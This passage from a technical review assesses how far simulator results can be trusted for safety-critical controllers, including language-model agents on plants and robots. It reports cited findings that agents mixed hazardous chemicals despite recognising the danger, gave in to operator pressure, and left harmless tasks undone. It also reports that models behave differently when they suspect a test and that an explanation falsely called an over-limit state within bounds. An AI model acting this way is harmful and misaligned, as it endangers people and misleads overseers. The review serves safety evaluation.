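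Mahboob and colleagues point out that robotics researchers usually run the weighted tests on the real system and use the simulator only to choose which conditions to test. Model error then affects the test's efficiency but does not bias the result. For the pump, however, this would mean cutting the power on the plant for seven seconds at a time.

### From model error to value error

The methods so far compare outcomes. Another approach is to measure the simulator's error at each step and calculate from that how wrong its final score can be. The standard result is the simulation lemma, which goes back to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh.

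Let a policy receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, with a discount factor $\gamma$, so that a reward $t$ steps in the future counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. The largest possible total is $1/(1-\gamma)$. For every state and action, the simulator's reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$, and its probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones by at most $\epsilon_T$ in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute differences. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma as

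$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V$ is the policy's expected total on the plant and $\hat V$ its total in the simulator. The same bound holds for a safety cost between 0 and 1.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible discounted total is 100. If the simulator's rewards are exact and its L1 transition error is $\epsilon_T = 0.01$, it assigns half a percentage point of probability to the wrong next states at each step. One wrong state can change the rest of the total by up to 100, so each step adds an error of up to $0.99 \times 0.005 \times 100 = 0.495$. Under the lemma, the discounted sum of these errors over all future steps can reach 49.5, about half the largest possible total.

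Lobel and Parr show that the true worst case is smaller. The original proof lets the simulator go wrong again in runs where it has already gone wrong, so it counts some probability twice. If $m = \epsilon_T/2$ is the share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong states, their corrected bound works out as

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_R + \gamma m}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma m)}$$

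which gives 33.1 in this case. No better bound is possible from the same information. For example, suppose that at every step the real machine has a 0.5% chance of jamming in a state that costs 1 per step from then on, and the simulator leaves this out. The simulated cost is 0 and the real cost is 33.1.

The bound depends heavily on the length of the task. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the same model error, the original bound is 0.45 out of 10. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the error from the transitions grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. According to Dann and colleagues, sharper analysis cannot remove this dependence, so improvements have to come from how developers train the simulator.

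The lemma's requirements are hard to meet on hardware. By the rule of three, ruling out an unknown jump that has a 0.5% chance of occurring from a single state and action takes about 600 real transitions with no unexpected jump. A pump with 100 temperature bands and 10 speeds would need 600,000 transitions, some of them starting from temperatures the operator wants to avoid. The survey also gives a version that uses the model's error on recorded data, plus a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that produced the data. This version needs less data, but the second term is large for policies that do something new.

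The L1 norm is also a poor measure for a plant like this one. If the simulator predicts 34.30 °C with certainty and the plant goes to 34.31 °C, the two distributions don't overlap, so the L1 error takes its maximum value of 2 and the bound is useless. For physical systems, it makes more sense to measure how far apart the predicted and actual values are, which here is 0.01 °C.

### Margins and conformance

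If the real temperature always stays within $e$ of the simulated one, and the simulated temperature never exceeds $40 - e$, then the real one never exceeds 40 °C. Engineers call this kind of closeness conformance, and it lets a safety result carry over from one system to the other.

*Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) also allows for differences in timing. Two trajectories are close if, for each moment in one, the other comes within $\varepsilon$ of its value at some moment no more than $\tau$ earlier or later. The pump simulator that produced every peak a minute late would pass this test with $\tau$ slightly over a minute, despite its poor RMSE. The 40 °C limit depends on the highest temperature, which this simulator gets right.

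Random systems need a looser definition, since even two runs of the same plant will differ. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how likely two systems are to meet the same requirement. For example, it tests whether a simplified model of a Toyota engine system matches the full model's start-up time. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) takes the worst case over the inputs the two systems might receive.

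We still need to find $e$ for the real plant. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) does this on hardware. The method puts the robot into randomly chosen states, gives it random commands, and compares where it ends up after one time step with where the model predicted. It takes the largest difference over $N$ samples as the gap. With confidence $1-(1-\epsilon)^N$, at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of further samples will stay within that gap. The reasoning is the same as for the rule of three, except that a "failure" is now a difference larger than any seen so far.

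They measured the gap for small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot, using a model with only a position and a heading. They then designed controllers in simulation with random disturbances up to the size of the gap. The controllers steered the real robots past obstacles without further tuning.

But the guarantee covers only single steps. For the pump, 300 samples at one-second steps, all within the gap, would show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of steps stay within it. A day has 86,400 steps, so more than 800 of them could still exceed the gap by any amount. The samples must also come from the states and commands that the new controller will produce. A wrong $h$ pushes the temperature the same way at every step, so its effects don't tend to cancel over time as those of random disturbances do.

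Errors of the second kind build up differently depending on the plant. Suppose the simulator's prediction is off by at most 0.1 °C per second. With the pump at 0.90, cooling counteracts the temperature error, which levels off at about 0.9 °C. A six-second power cut removes this effect, so the error grows by another 0.6 °C to 1.5 °C. The simulated peak of 38.6 °C was only 1.4 °C below the limit, so the simulated pass does not show that the real system would stay within it. It would show this if the error per second were 0.09 °C. On a plant that is unstable without control, such as a drone, errors can grow much faster.

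### Gap functions

A single number for the gap is wasteful if the model is accurate in most conditions and poor in a few. A simulation-gap function $\gamma(x,u)$ gives a separate limit for each state $x$ and action $u$:

$$|\hat f(x,u) - f(x,u)| \le \gamma(x,u)$$

Here $f$ is the next state according to the simple model, and $\hat f$ is the next state of the system it represents. The designer treats the gap between the two as a disturbance and looks for a controller that stays safe under every disturbance no larger than this gap.

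In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) fit a neural network to the differences between the simulator and the real system at a grid of sample points. They assume that neither the real difference nor the network's output can change faster than a known rate, and they add an allowance for how much each could change between sample points. Under this assumption, the guarantee holds everywhere and does not rely on statistics.

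The allowance can be large. In their example of a small wheeled robot, the network's own limit for one direction is 0.11 m per step, and their listed rates and grid spacing add an allowance of about 0.2 m. The total of 0.31 m is slightly more than the robot can travel in one step at full speed. A finer grid would reduce the allowance, but collecting the data and training already took about a day and a half.

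Sangeerth and Jagtap use simulators in place of the "real" system. They compare models consisting of a few equations with a robot in Gazebo and a pendulum in PyBullet, arguing that such simulators closely resemble reality. Their guarantee therefore connects a simple model to a detailed one. Extending it to the physical system would also require measuring the gap between the detailed simulator and the hardware.

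Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, found a problem with this approach's assumption that the detailed simulator is free of randomness. They took a controller from earlier work that made this assumption and ran it in Gazebo 1,000 times from the same starting point. It hit an obstacle in 44 runs. Their new version bounds, with a stated probability, the difference between the simple model and the detailed simulator's average next state. It requires a known limit on the simulator's variance and many repeated runs from each sampled state and action. A simulator can restart from the same state thousands of times, but doing this on a cooling plant would be very slow. They too used Gazebo and PyBullet as the systems to match.

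### A penalty for disagreement

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, build the model error into training. They start from domain randomisation and prove a bound on the real cost of a policy $\pi$:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \overline{C}_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\overline{D}_W$$

$\overline{C}_{\text{sim}}$ is the average cost over the randomised simulators. $\overline{D}_W$ is the average Wasserstein distance between simulated and real next states. It depends on how far apart the states are, so 34.30 and 34.31 °C count as nearly the same. $L_C$ is how fast the expected future cost can change with the state.

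Nobody can calculate the second term without data from the plant. As and colleagues replace it with the disagreement $v(s,a)$ among the simulators about the next state, and train the policy on the penalised cost

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\,v(s,a)$$

If the penalty is at least as large as the true error term, a policy that keeps the penalised cost within the limit also keeps the real cost within it. For the penalty to be that large, the real plant must be close to the average of the simulators, the simulators' predictions must always differ by some minimum amount, and the developer must choose a large enough $\lambda$.

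Like the ensemble penalty, this one fails when all the simulators make the same wrong prediction. Suppose the pump simulators use different values of $h$ but the same value of $C$, 80. In a power cut no water flows, so $h$ has no effect and every simulator predicts the same warming. Their disagreement is zero at the most dangerous moment, even if the real $C$ is 60.

As and colleagues trained policies purely in simulation, then ran each one five times on a fast remote-controlled car or ten times on a four-legged robot. SPiDR's average cost stayed within the limit on both machines. Ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but went far over it on both machines. SPiDR also did the task better on the car, because the other policies often overshot the target. The four-legged robot never fell in SPiDR's trials, whereas a competing method with its default settings followed its commands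 in only 12% of trials.

These are among the few results here from real machines, but the samples are small. Ten trials of one policy without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 26%. SPiDR needs no hardware data for training, so its guarantee depends entirely on the assumption that the simulated dynamics bracket those of the real plant closely enough.

### Testing a new policy on the old one's data

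*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026) presents Dejavu, a method whose safety guarantee doesn't depend on the simulator. It applies when a safe policy already runs on the plant and a developer has trained a replacement in simulation. Dejavu estimates the replacement's cost from records of the old policy before the replacement controls the plant.

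It does so with a form of importance sampling that reweights actions instead of conditions. For each recorded run, it compares how likely the new policy $\tilde\pi$ and the old policy $\pi$ were to choose the recorded actions:

$$X = \sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

The average of $X$ over many runs is the new policy's expected cost on the real plant, because the records come from that plant. Dejavu computes an upper confidence bound on this average, adds an allowance for costs beyond the end of the recordings, and deploys the new policy only if the total is below the limit. The bound stays valid no matter how often the operator checks it, so the test can stop as soon as the policy passes.

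A plant that gets a new policy every month also runs the risk that, among many policies tested, an unsafe one passes by luck. To limit this risk, Dejavu divides a fixed allowance for error among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half the allowance, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than the whole. The actual method wastes less of the allowance because when a test succeeds, its share goes to later tests. The probability that at least one deployed policy exceeds the cost limit then stays below the allowance. In the experiments the allowance was 10%, which included the risk that the first policy was unsafe.

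The method needs an old policy that varies its actions. Records from a controller that always holds the pump at 0.70 contain nothing about 0.60. If the old policy chooses 0.70 in 80% of steps and 0.60 in the rest, and the new policy does the reverse, each step at 0.60 multiplies the run's weight by 4. A run with ten such steps in a row gets a weight of about a million, and a few such runs would dominate the average. In practice, the new policy has to stay close to the old one, so the plant changes its behaviour in small steps. Tangri and Calliess also cap the weights. If the cap takes effect, the estimated cost is too low, which is the unsafe direction, but the records show when this may be happening.

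Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks. The "production" system was again a simulation, and training used a second, deliberately optimistic simulator. Over 20 training runs per task, Dejavu met its safety guarantee and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older method of the same type was safe but hardly improved on the initial policy. SPiDR was also safe but earned less than Dejavu, and its penalty had to be tuned for each task. A method that learned directly on the production system earned the most reward but often broke the safety limit.

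This takes a lot of data. Two of the tasks allowed up to ten million production steps, which would take about 116 days on a pump with one decision per second. A poor simulator doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it tends to produce policies that are closer to the limit or over it. When random variation dominates, halving a policy's distance from the limit roughly quadruples the number of runs it needs to pass.

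As in most constrained reinforcement learning, the limit applies to the average cost, so a policy that passes may still overheat the machine on some days. Dejavu also assumes that the plant does not change and that the runs are separate, with starting conditions drawn from the same distribution. Tangri and Calliess list systems that run continuously and drift over time as future work. A cooling plant with deposits building up in its pipes is one such system.

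## What changes when the controller is a language-model agent

The learned policies described so far map numeric inputs to numeric outputs almost instantly. A controller built on a language model also reads alarms and manuals, takes seconds or minutes to respond, and may change its decision when an operator argues against it. A simulator that returns only temperatures leaves out much of what determines how such a controller behaves.

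### From readings to a command

For the pump, a program would first write the sensor values as text, such as "machine 38.6 °C and rising, pump speed 0.70, limit 40 °C". The language model reads this along with its standing instructions. It may call tools, which are programs that look up a maintenance record or run a calculation, and read what they return. It then writes a command in a fixed format. Another program checks the format and passes the new speed to the pump.

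*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a simple setup in which a language model only advises the human operator of a reactor test rig. The model's prompt contains the operating limits, such as 80 °C for the coolant loops.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a longer chain for a simulated chemical plant. A statistical monitor detects unusual behaviour, a diagnosis step ranks the possible faults, and a planner retrieves the relevant equipment and procedures. A language model then proposes up to three commands. It can change a target or start a spare pump, but eight conventional controllers still run the valves, and 11 interlocks can override the model and the controllers. A test has to include the controllers and interlocks, because they may correct a bad command or prevent a good one from working.

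### What the test bed has to add

**Response time.** Gymnasium simulators pause while the controller computes, which matters far more for a language model than for a small neural network. Naug and colleagues report that their models took 1.1 seconds to give a short explanation of a cooling decision, 4.8 seconds for a detailed one and 15 seconds for a very detailed one. Suppose the pump loses power at 34.3 °C and the agent has to start a spare. The machine would be at 35.7, 40.3 and 53.4 °C after those delays, but a paused simulator would show 34.3 °C in all three cases. A command needs fewer words than an explanation, but reasoning and failed tool calls can add to the delay.

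Vyas and Mercangöz also pause the plant, and they warn against reading their results as evidence of real-time performance. In their fastest scenario, the plant shuts down 6.9 minutes after a pump fails. In a separate test, their monitor took two minutes to confirm this fault, which leaves about five minutes for diagnosis, planning and up to four proposals.

**Alarms and manuals.** One fault can set off several of the 22 alarms in OperAItor, and the agent has to work out the common cause. *OntoAct* (2026) gives agents a set of maintenance records and a limited number of turns to find and repair a hidden fault. The factory runs on a server for the video game Factorio, so this tests the use of records more than knowledge of real equipment. A test for the pump could include the 30-second restart interlock in the manual and check whether the agent takes it into account.

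**Tool failures.** The simulator should make some tool calls time out, return old readings or report success when nothing has happened. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested language models that control a simulated robot arm. In 37% of the harmless tasks that the models left unfinished, a tool call had failed first, partly because the arm could not reach everything.

A real operator answers questions, insists, and sometimes contradicts the written procedure. *Ludi 0.1* (2026) puts a scripted user in a simulated home, where the agent has the same tools and prompt as on the real robot. When the agent refuses a request in SayDo, a scripted operator sends up to three messages: a reassurance, an appeal to authority, and a complaint about the problems the refusal causes.

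In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026), agents managed a simulated wheat crop for 241 days. Each run took 964 calls to a language model and about 24 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The agents did about as well as a reinforcement-learning policy in the weather used to train that policy, and better after a change of year, place and soil. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two simulated environments, and managing a crop leaves plenty of time for each decision.

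**Repeated trials.** Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same readings can lead to different commands. If an agent makes a dangerous choice in 10% of runs, a tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Alt ran every combination of model, task and condition ten times, while Vyas and Mercangöz ran each of theirs once.

Three of the six models in SayDo are closed systems that their developers may change or withdraw. A model with a new version, prompt or set of tools is a new controller, even if its name stays the same. The operator needs to record all three and repeat the tests when any of them changes.

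### LC-Opt's language models

LC-Opt's language-model controllers learned by imitation, a process called distillation. Naug and colleagues recorded the readings and actions of a trained reinforcement-learning policy, then trained language models to produce the same actions. They gave each recorded state $s$ a weight of

$$l(s) = \log \pi(a^*\mid s) - \min_a \log \pi(a\mid s)$$

where $a^*$ is the action that the policy $\pi$ chose. The weight is large when the policy strongly prefers that action to the alternatives, so the language model sees more of the situations in which a wrong action would matter.

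The best of these controllers, which used Qwen, achieved lower average blade temperatures and lower tower power than the rules, and did better than the policy it had learned from. This could happen if imitation smooths out some erratic actions. But the average temperature can be low while one blade group overheats, so this is weak evidence about the 40 °C limit.

Naug and colleagues also distilled the policy into decision trees, and the results show that a small loss of reward can be misleading. The tree for the cabinets earned an average of 1,695, only 1.6% less than the original policy's 1,722. But in the main experiment, the rule-based controller earned 1,697 and kept the blade groups in the temperature band 77% of the time, while the best policy earned 1,726 and did so 96% of the time. The runs differed, so the comparison is rough, but a 1.6% loss seems enough to eliminate most of the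 policy's advantage over the rules. The tree's coolant setpoints also had a large average error, 4.4 °C.

In Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Agentic LLM-Based Digital Twin for Liquid Cooling*, the language-model controller is meant to work within a larger group of agents. One reads the sensors, another issues commands, others look for faults or monitor the agents, and they all communicate over a shared message bus. The published results cover the distilled controllers and the explanations, but not the bus. A test of the bus would delay some messages, so that the control agent acts on an old temperature reading, and have two agents request different settings at once.

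### A plausible explanation of a bad action

Naug and colleagues also gave language models the readings and actions of the reinforcement-learning policy and asked them to explain the actions. People who knew the field judged whether each explanation matched the data, covered the whole action and was factually correct.

In one published example, the temperatures of the three blade groups are 315.45, 314.04 and 311.25, with no unit. LC-Opt reports temperatures in kelvin, and 315 °C would be absurd for a water-cooled server. Subtracting 273.15 gives the temperatures in Celsius:

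| Blade group | Temperature | Heat | Share of coolant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.30 °C | 46.8 kW | 24% |
| 2 | 40.89 °C | 46.8 kW | 35% |
| 3 | 38.10 °C | 31.6 kW | 41% |

The policy responded with the 40.95 °C coolant command mentioned earlier. The language model wrote that the readings "remain within tolerable bounds" and that the warmer coolant would save energy. But two of the three blade groups were above the benchmark's limit of 40 °C, and the coolant would be warmer than groups 2 and 3. The model also wrote that branch 3 received the most coolant to target demand, but group 3 was the coolest and produced the least heat.

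The human expert missed the mistake about the temperatures. In the published assessment, the expert agrees that the setpoint rose because temperatures were moderate, and objects only that the explanation does not cover the other values.

This kind of explanation is a guess about another program's action, and a fluent model can give a reason for almost any action. In another example, a model wrote that the system had run reliably "over the past several months", although LC-Opt's default data cover one day. Two models described what appears to be the same moment, with cabinet 5 at 26.38 °C and a target of about 40 °C. One wrote that the system was within acceptable parameters, and the other that it was probably overcooled.

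A plausible explanation is therefore not evidence of safety. One line of code comparing 42.30 with 40 would have been more useful here. Explanations can still suggest things to try. In another example, the model proposed moving coolant from one branch to a busier one. The expert liked the idea, and the simulator could test it directly. Researchers could test whether the explanations can reveal bad actions by adding deliberately dangerous actions to the data and counting how many the model flags.

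An agent can explain a hazard correctly and still act unsafely. In one SayDo run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to combine a bottle of bleach with one of hydrochloric acid. It recognised that the mixture would release chlorine gas and decided to mention this in its final report, but mixed them anyway. Across the benchmark, models had identified the hazard beforehand in 73% of the unsafe runs.

### Agent benchmarks for other physical systems

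SayDo gives the clearest evidence that agents need testing in a control loop. It has eleven laboratory and household tasks, each with a harmless-sounding instruction and a hazard in the scene. It presents each task in six ways, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. Across six models, the share of runs with a dangerous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator, and for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash it rose from 2% to 80%.

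The three closed models showed no measurable increase but had other problems. In a control loop, Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original dangerous instruction in only 2 of 220 runs, but gave in to the operator in 54 more. The two GPT models never gave in, but left 20% and 28% of the harmless control-loop tasks unfinished.

No one has confirmed these rates on a physical robot. The simulator also doesn't model chemistry. It attaches a label such as "bleach" to a liquid and moves the label when the robot pours. This is enough to test whether a model will choose to mix two chemicals, but not whether a real arm would spill them. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) likewise notes that a benchmark can't test whether an agent knows that sponges absorb liquid if the simulated sponge doesn't absorb any.

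OperAItor tests what should happen between a proposal and its execution. Without an agent, 18 of its 20 fault scenarios end in a plant shutdown. The results with GPT-5 nano, allowed to make repeated decisions, depended on the check:

| Check on the agent's proposals | Shutdowns out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Valid format only | 9 |
| Review by a second call to the same model | 11 |
| Simulation of the next 30 minutes | 5 |
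| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 |

With the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B, shutdowns rose from 13 to 15 when the model reviewed its own proposals, but fell to 7 with fixed rules. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes.

Each scenario was run only once, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. For example, 9 shutdowns and 5 shutdowns differ by four scenarios. Even if all four favoured the simulation check, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. The models are also small by current standards, so the counts are weak evidence of what the strongest agents would do.

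The plant is hypothetical, so its simulation can be verified but not validated against a real plant. Vyas and Mercangöz verified its numerical accuracy, for example by cutting the time step to a quarter, which changed the tested temperatures by about 0.001 °C. The simulation check also uses an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its current faults. On real equipment, the copy would be wrong in places and, like the pump simulator with the wrong heat capacity, could approve an action that breaks the limit.

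*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents look for the power-grid equipment failures that would cause the most trouble and propose remedies. The agent can use simulation tools but has a limited budget for validating its ideas. A hidden program then recalculates whether the proposal is physically valid, so a bad solution can't pass because its report is well written. The benchmark covers only steady states, so it can't show what happens in the seconds after a breaker opens.

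*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers industrial equipment maintenance with over 140 human-written questions, four specialised agents and a database in place of live sensors. According to *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (2026), a language model does the scoring. This setup can test whether an agent finds and interprets the right records, but not how a machine would respond to the agent's commands.

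Buildings provide a little evidence from real operation. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) reviewed 15 studies of heating and cooling control with language models and found that 12 used only simulation. The real-building evidence comes mostly from one office programme, which reported energy savings of 47.9% over about seven and a half weeks. *ThermoLLM* (2026) adds that dissatisfaction with comfort fell by 26.3%. But a few weeks in one office can't cover a full year of weather, and missing a comfort target is less serious than exceeding a limit that protects equipment. *Buildrix* (2026) notes that earlier agent benchmarks in building engineering did not compare agents with engineers on the same tasks.

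### Benchmarks the model may have read

A language model may have been trained on the benchmark's paper, code and example solutions from the internet, whereas a reinforcement-learning policy learns only from training that its developer controls. LC-Opt publishes its default weather and heat data, its rules and a set of logged actions. OperAItor publishes its fault scenarios, so a model trained later could have memorized that the first scenario is a failed reflux pump and that the answer is to start the spare, and it would then score well without diagnosing the fault.

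Researchers can test for memorization by renaming the equipment, moving the faults to different times and changing the numbers in ways that keep the task equally hard. If the score drops sharply, memory probably contributed to the original score. A hidden set of tasks is another remedy, and Alt is building one for SayDo.

### Tests the model may recognise

An agent may also work out that it is in a test and behave more carefully than it would on a real plant. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models. This makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret, because the model's readable reasoning may not show whether it suspected it was being tested.

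Simulators give an agent many clues that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier findings that models pick up on test-related vocabulary, tools for submitting answers and unusually formal conversations. If the simulator pauses the plant while the agent thinks, the agent could also notice that the pump's clock hasn't moved after a minute of thinking. *Trilemma* (2026), which studied agents in a simulated workplace, lists a similar remark that time moves very slowly between calls.

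Some researchers have measured whether models in physical simulators recognize that they are being tested. Alt searched the visible reasoning in runs with a hazard and found signs that the model suspected a test in 19% of the runs that asked for a single answer and 6% of those in a control loop. Most of these signs came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted dangerously in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of its other runs.

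If suspicion caused this difference, a controller that suspected a test every time would score 24% on the benchmark even if its real rate were 39%. But suspicion may not be the cause, because an obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. Alt found in early versions that models often suspected a test when the hazard appeared immediately; the final version starts with one or two harmless tasks. Suspicion also doesn't always lead to caution. In the run with the bleach and acid, the model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test, guessed that it was supposed to pour, and did so.

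These rates also miss any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. The GPT models returned too little reasoning to measure, and Claude Fable 5.2 returned only summaries.

*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes an attempt to remove signs that a life-support habitat was simulated. Early on, agents inferred that it was a simulation from clues such as timestamps that counted up from zero, placeholder names for the crew, and people who sometimes vanished from their compartments. After the researchers corrected such details, words like "simulation" appeared in only three reports over 672 runs, and the agent did not claim to be in a simulation in any of them. The paper acknowledges that the corrections changed what the agents wrote but do not guarantee that the agents believed the habitat was real.

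Neither measurement comes from a cooling plant, but the same corrections would be easy to make there. LC-Opt's variable names include "FrontierNode", which a model could use to identify the benchmark if it had read about it in training. Researchers could run the same agent twice, once with the original names and once with ordinary equipment labels, real dates and a moving clock, then compare how often it breaks the temperature limit.

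## Credibility standards and staged tests on hardware

Medical regulators, space agencies, airlines and car makers have written rules for when simulation results may inform a safety decision. Most of these rules set how much evidence a decision needs and leave the choice of tests to people who know the physical system.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

The clearest procedure comes from medical devices. ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), which engineers call V&V 40, asks for more credibility the more a decision relies on the model. It works in five steps:

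1. State the question that someone has to answer.
2. State the context of use, including any evidence that does not come from the model.
3. Rate the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision. Together they give the model risk.
4. Set the evidence required, in proportion to that risk.
5. Collect the evidence and judge whether the model is fit for the context of use.

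CMAC's *Stage 7*, guidance from a British research centre for medicines manufacturing, calls for more development or validation if the model falls short. The operator can also narrow the context of use, or add a physical test so that less depends on the model.

NASA's standard for models and simulations also weighs influence against consequence. Its 2016 edition rates eight factors separately, including validation, input data and the robustness of the results. Separate ratings make weak validation easier to notice, even when the software checks are thorough.

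In *Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?*, Hall and Turner (2025) describe a similar US Navy process. They compare validation to gradually shining a light on a model, rather than flipping a switch from "not validated" to "validated".

To see how this works, take the cautious controller that holds the pump at 0.90, and ask whether it may run unattended all summer with an operator on call. Suppose the plant's records cover ordinary running well but include only three power cuts, all with the water at 20 °C. The simulator then supplies nearly all the evidence about power cuts in summer, so its influence is high. The consequence is moderate, because a separate trip shuts the machine down at 45 °C and a wrong decision would cost a day's work. An engineer might set these requirements:

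| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Halving the time step changes the peak by less than 0.1 °C | A coarse step can miss a power cut |
| Measurements put $C$ above 67.5 kJ per degree | Below that, a six-second cut breaks the 40 °C limit |
| The simulator predicts the three recorded peaks to within 1 °C | The simulated peak, 38.6 °C, leaves only 1.4 °C |
| The comparison covers summer water temperatures | The machine runs hottest then |

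Suppose the simulator meets all of these except the last. Before planning more measurements, the engineer should run the simulator with water at 26 °C. The machine settles at 37.1 °C and reaches 44.6 °C in a six-second cut. Even an error of 4 °C would not bring that below the limit, so the simulator is good enough to reject the controller for hot days, though not to approve it. Running the pump at full speed would lower the peak only to 43.5 °C. The plant needs backup power for the pump, or the approval has to exclude days when the water is warmer than 20 °C.

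A model can also be useful with much less influence. In ASME's (2026) worked example of V&V 40, a simulation identifies the worst-case size of a knee implant component for fatigue testing. The pump's operator could similarly use the simulator to choose the most demanding conditions and then test those on the plant.

### Tolerances and levels

Aviation regulators go further and set numerical tolerances. US rules require a full flight simulator to reproduce manoeuvres from flight tests of the aircraft. In a normal climb, for example, the airspeed must match to within 3 knots and the rate of climb to within 5% or 100 feet per minute. Pilots also fly and judge the simulator, and its operator repeats the measured tests every year.

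Passing the tests is little evidence that a simulator is accurate for manoeuvres outside the test list. In 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration added simulator requirements for full stalls, in which the wings lose much of their lift, because airlines were about to start training pilots to recover from them. A simulator that matched the aircraft in ordinary flight could still reproduce a stall inaccurately. Airlines know in advance which manoeuvres they will teach, but a learned controller may use manoeuvres that nobody thought to test.

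prostep ivip's *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), a white paper by the car suppliers Bosch and ZF and the consultancy UNITY, starts from what the simulation is for:

| Level | Permitted use | What the simulation must predict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trend behaviour | Compare early designs | Key behaviour, well enough to choose between them |
| 2. Quantitative predictions | Prepare physical tests | Behaviour, well enough to expect a prototype to pass |
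| 3. Design evaluation | Reduce the number of physical tests | Behaviour over the main working range, with statistical proof |
| 4. Virtual verification and validation | Replace physical tests | Behaviour over the full working range, including the effect of uncertain inputs |

LC-Opt seems to belong at level 1, because its validation covers a single day and leaves out the valves. Levels 3 and 4 would need evidence over far more of the plant's working range.

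The white paper also distinguishes credibility from fidelity. A simple model whose error is well known can be more credible than a detailed one whose error nobody has measured. This favours the single pump equation over an elaborate fluid simulation, as long as someone has shown that the equation is accurate to 1 °C where it matters.

The white paper's advice on reporting is more debatable. In one of its examples, engineers had simulated an overload on a steering system, but a physical test still went ahead because the simulation report did not state whether the design met its requirements. The white paper therefore recommends that simulations give a pass or fail result. Managers need a clear answer, but passing by 9 °C supports a very different decision from passing by 1.4 °C, so the report should also give the margin and the model's error.

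A level can also go out of date. The US National Academies' 2023 report on digital twins advises treating verification, validation and uncertainty assessment as a continual process, because the plant, the model and the decisions all change. A one-off assessment suits a steering system with a fixed design better than it suits the pump, whose pipes slowly clog. For the pump, continual assessment means estimating $h$ again every few weeks and withdrawing the approval if deposits reduce $h$ below the value that the approval assumed.

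The Academies also define a digital twin more strictly than most benchmark developers do. Their definition, which Zhang and colleagues adopt for DCVerse, requires information to flow continuously in both directions between the twin and the physical system. LC-Opt has no live connection to Frontier, so by this definition it is a simulator derived from a twin.

### The rules for automated driving

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers may submit evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, but simulation alone is not enough. The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, such as one in which the vehicle has to stop for a pedestrian crossing the lane at 5 km/h.

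The regulation applies the same idea of model risk as V&V 40. Each simulation tool is assessed on how badly an error could hurt people and how much the tool's results influence the driving system. Some tools then need a full credibility assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides for those in between.

A full assessment covers numerical errors, sensitivity to the inputs and comparison with real measurements. Manufacturers must also show that they searched widely for combinations of inputs that make the simulator unstable or unrealistic. If a model includes randomness, they must be able to repeat a run exactly. This requirement would have helped with the driving simulators that gave different results for the same test. Unlike the flight-simulator rules, the regulation lets manufacturers choose how far simulated results may differ from real ones, but they must justify that tolerance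 for the purpose of the test.

These requirements still apply in late 2026. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated valet parking but did not change the part on simulation.

The equivalent UN regulation is not yet in force. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum had approved new rules requiring virtual test tools to meet credibility criteria, and that the rules should take effect in about a month. But the United Nations (2026) circulated the draft of Regulation 185 on 30 July and gave countries six months to object. The regulation can take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

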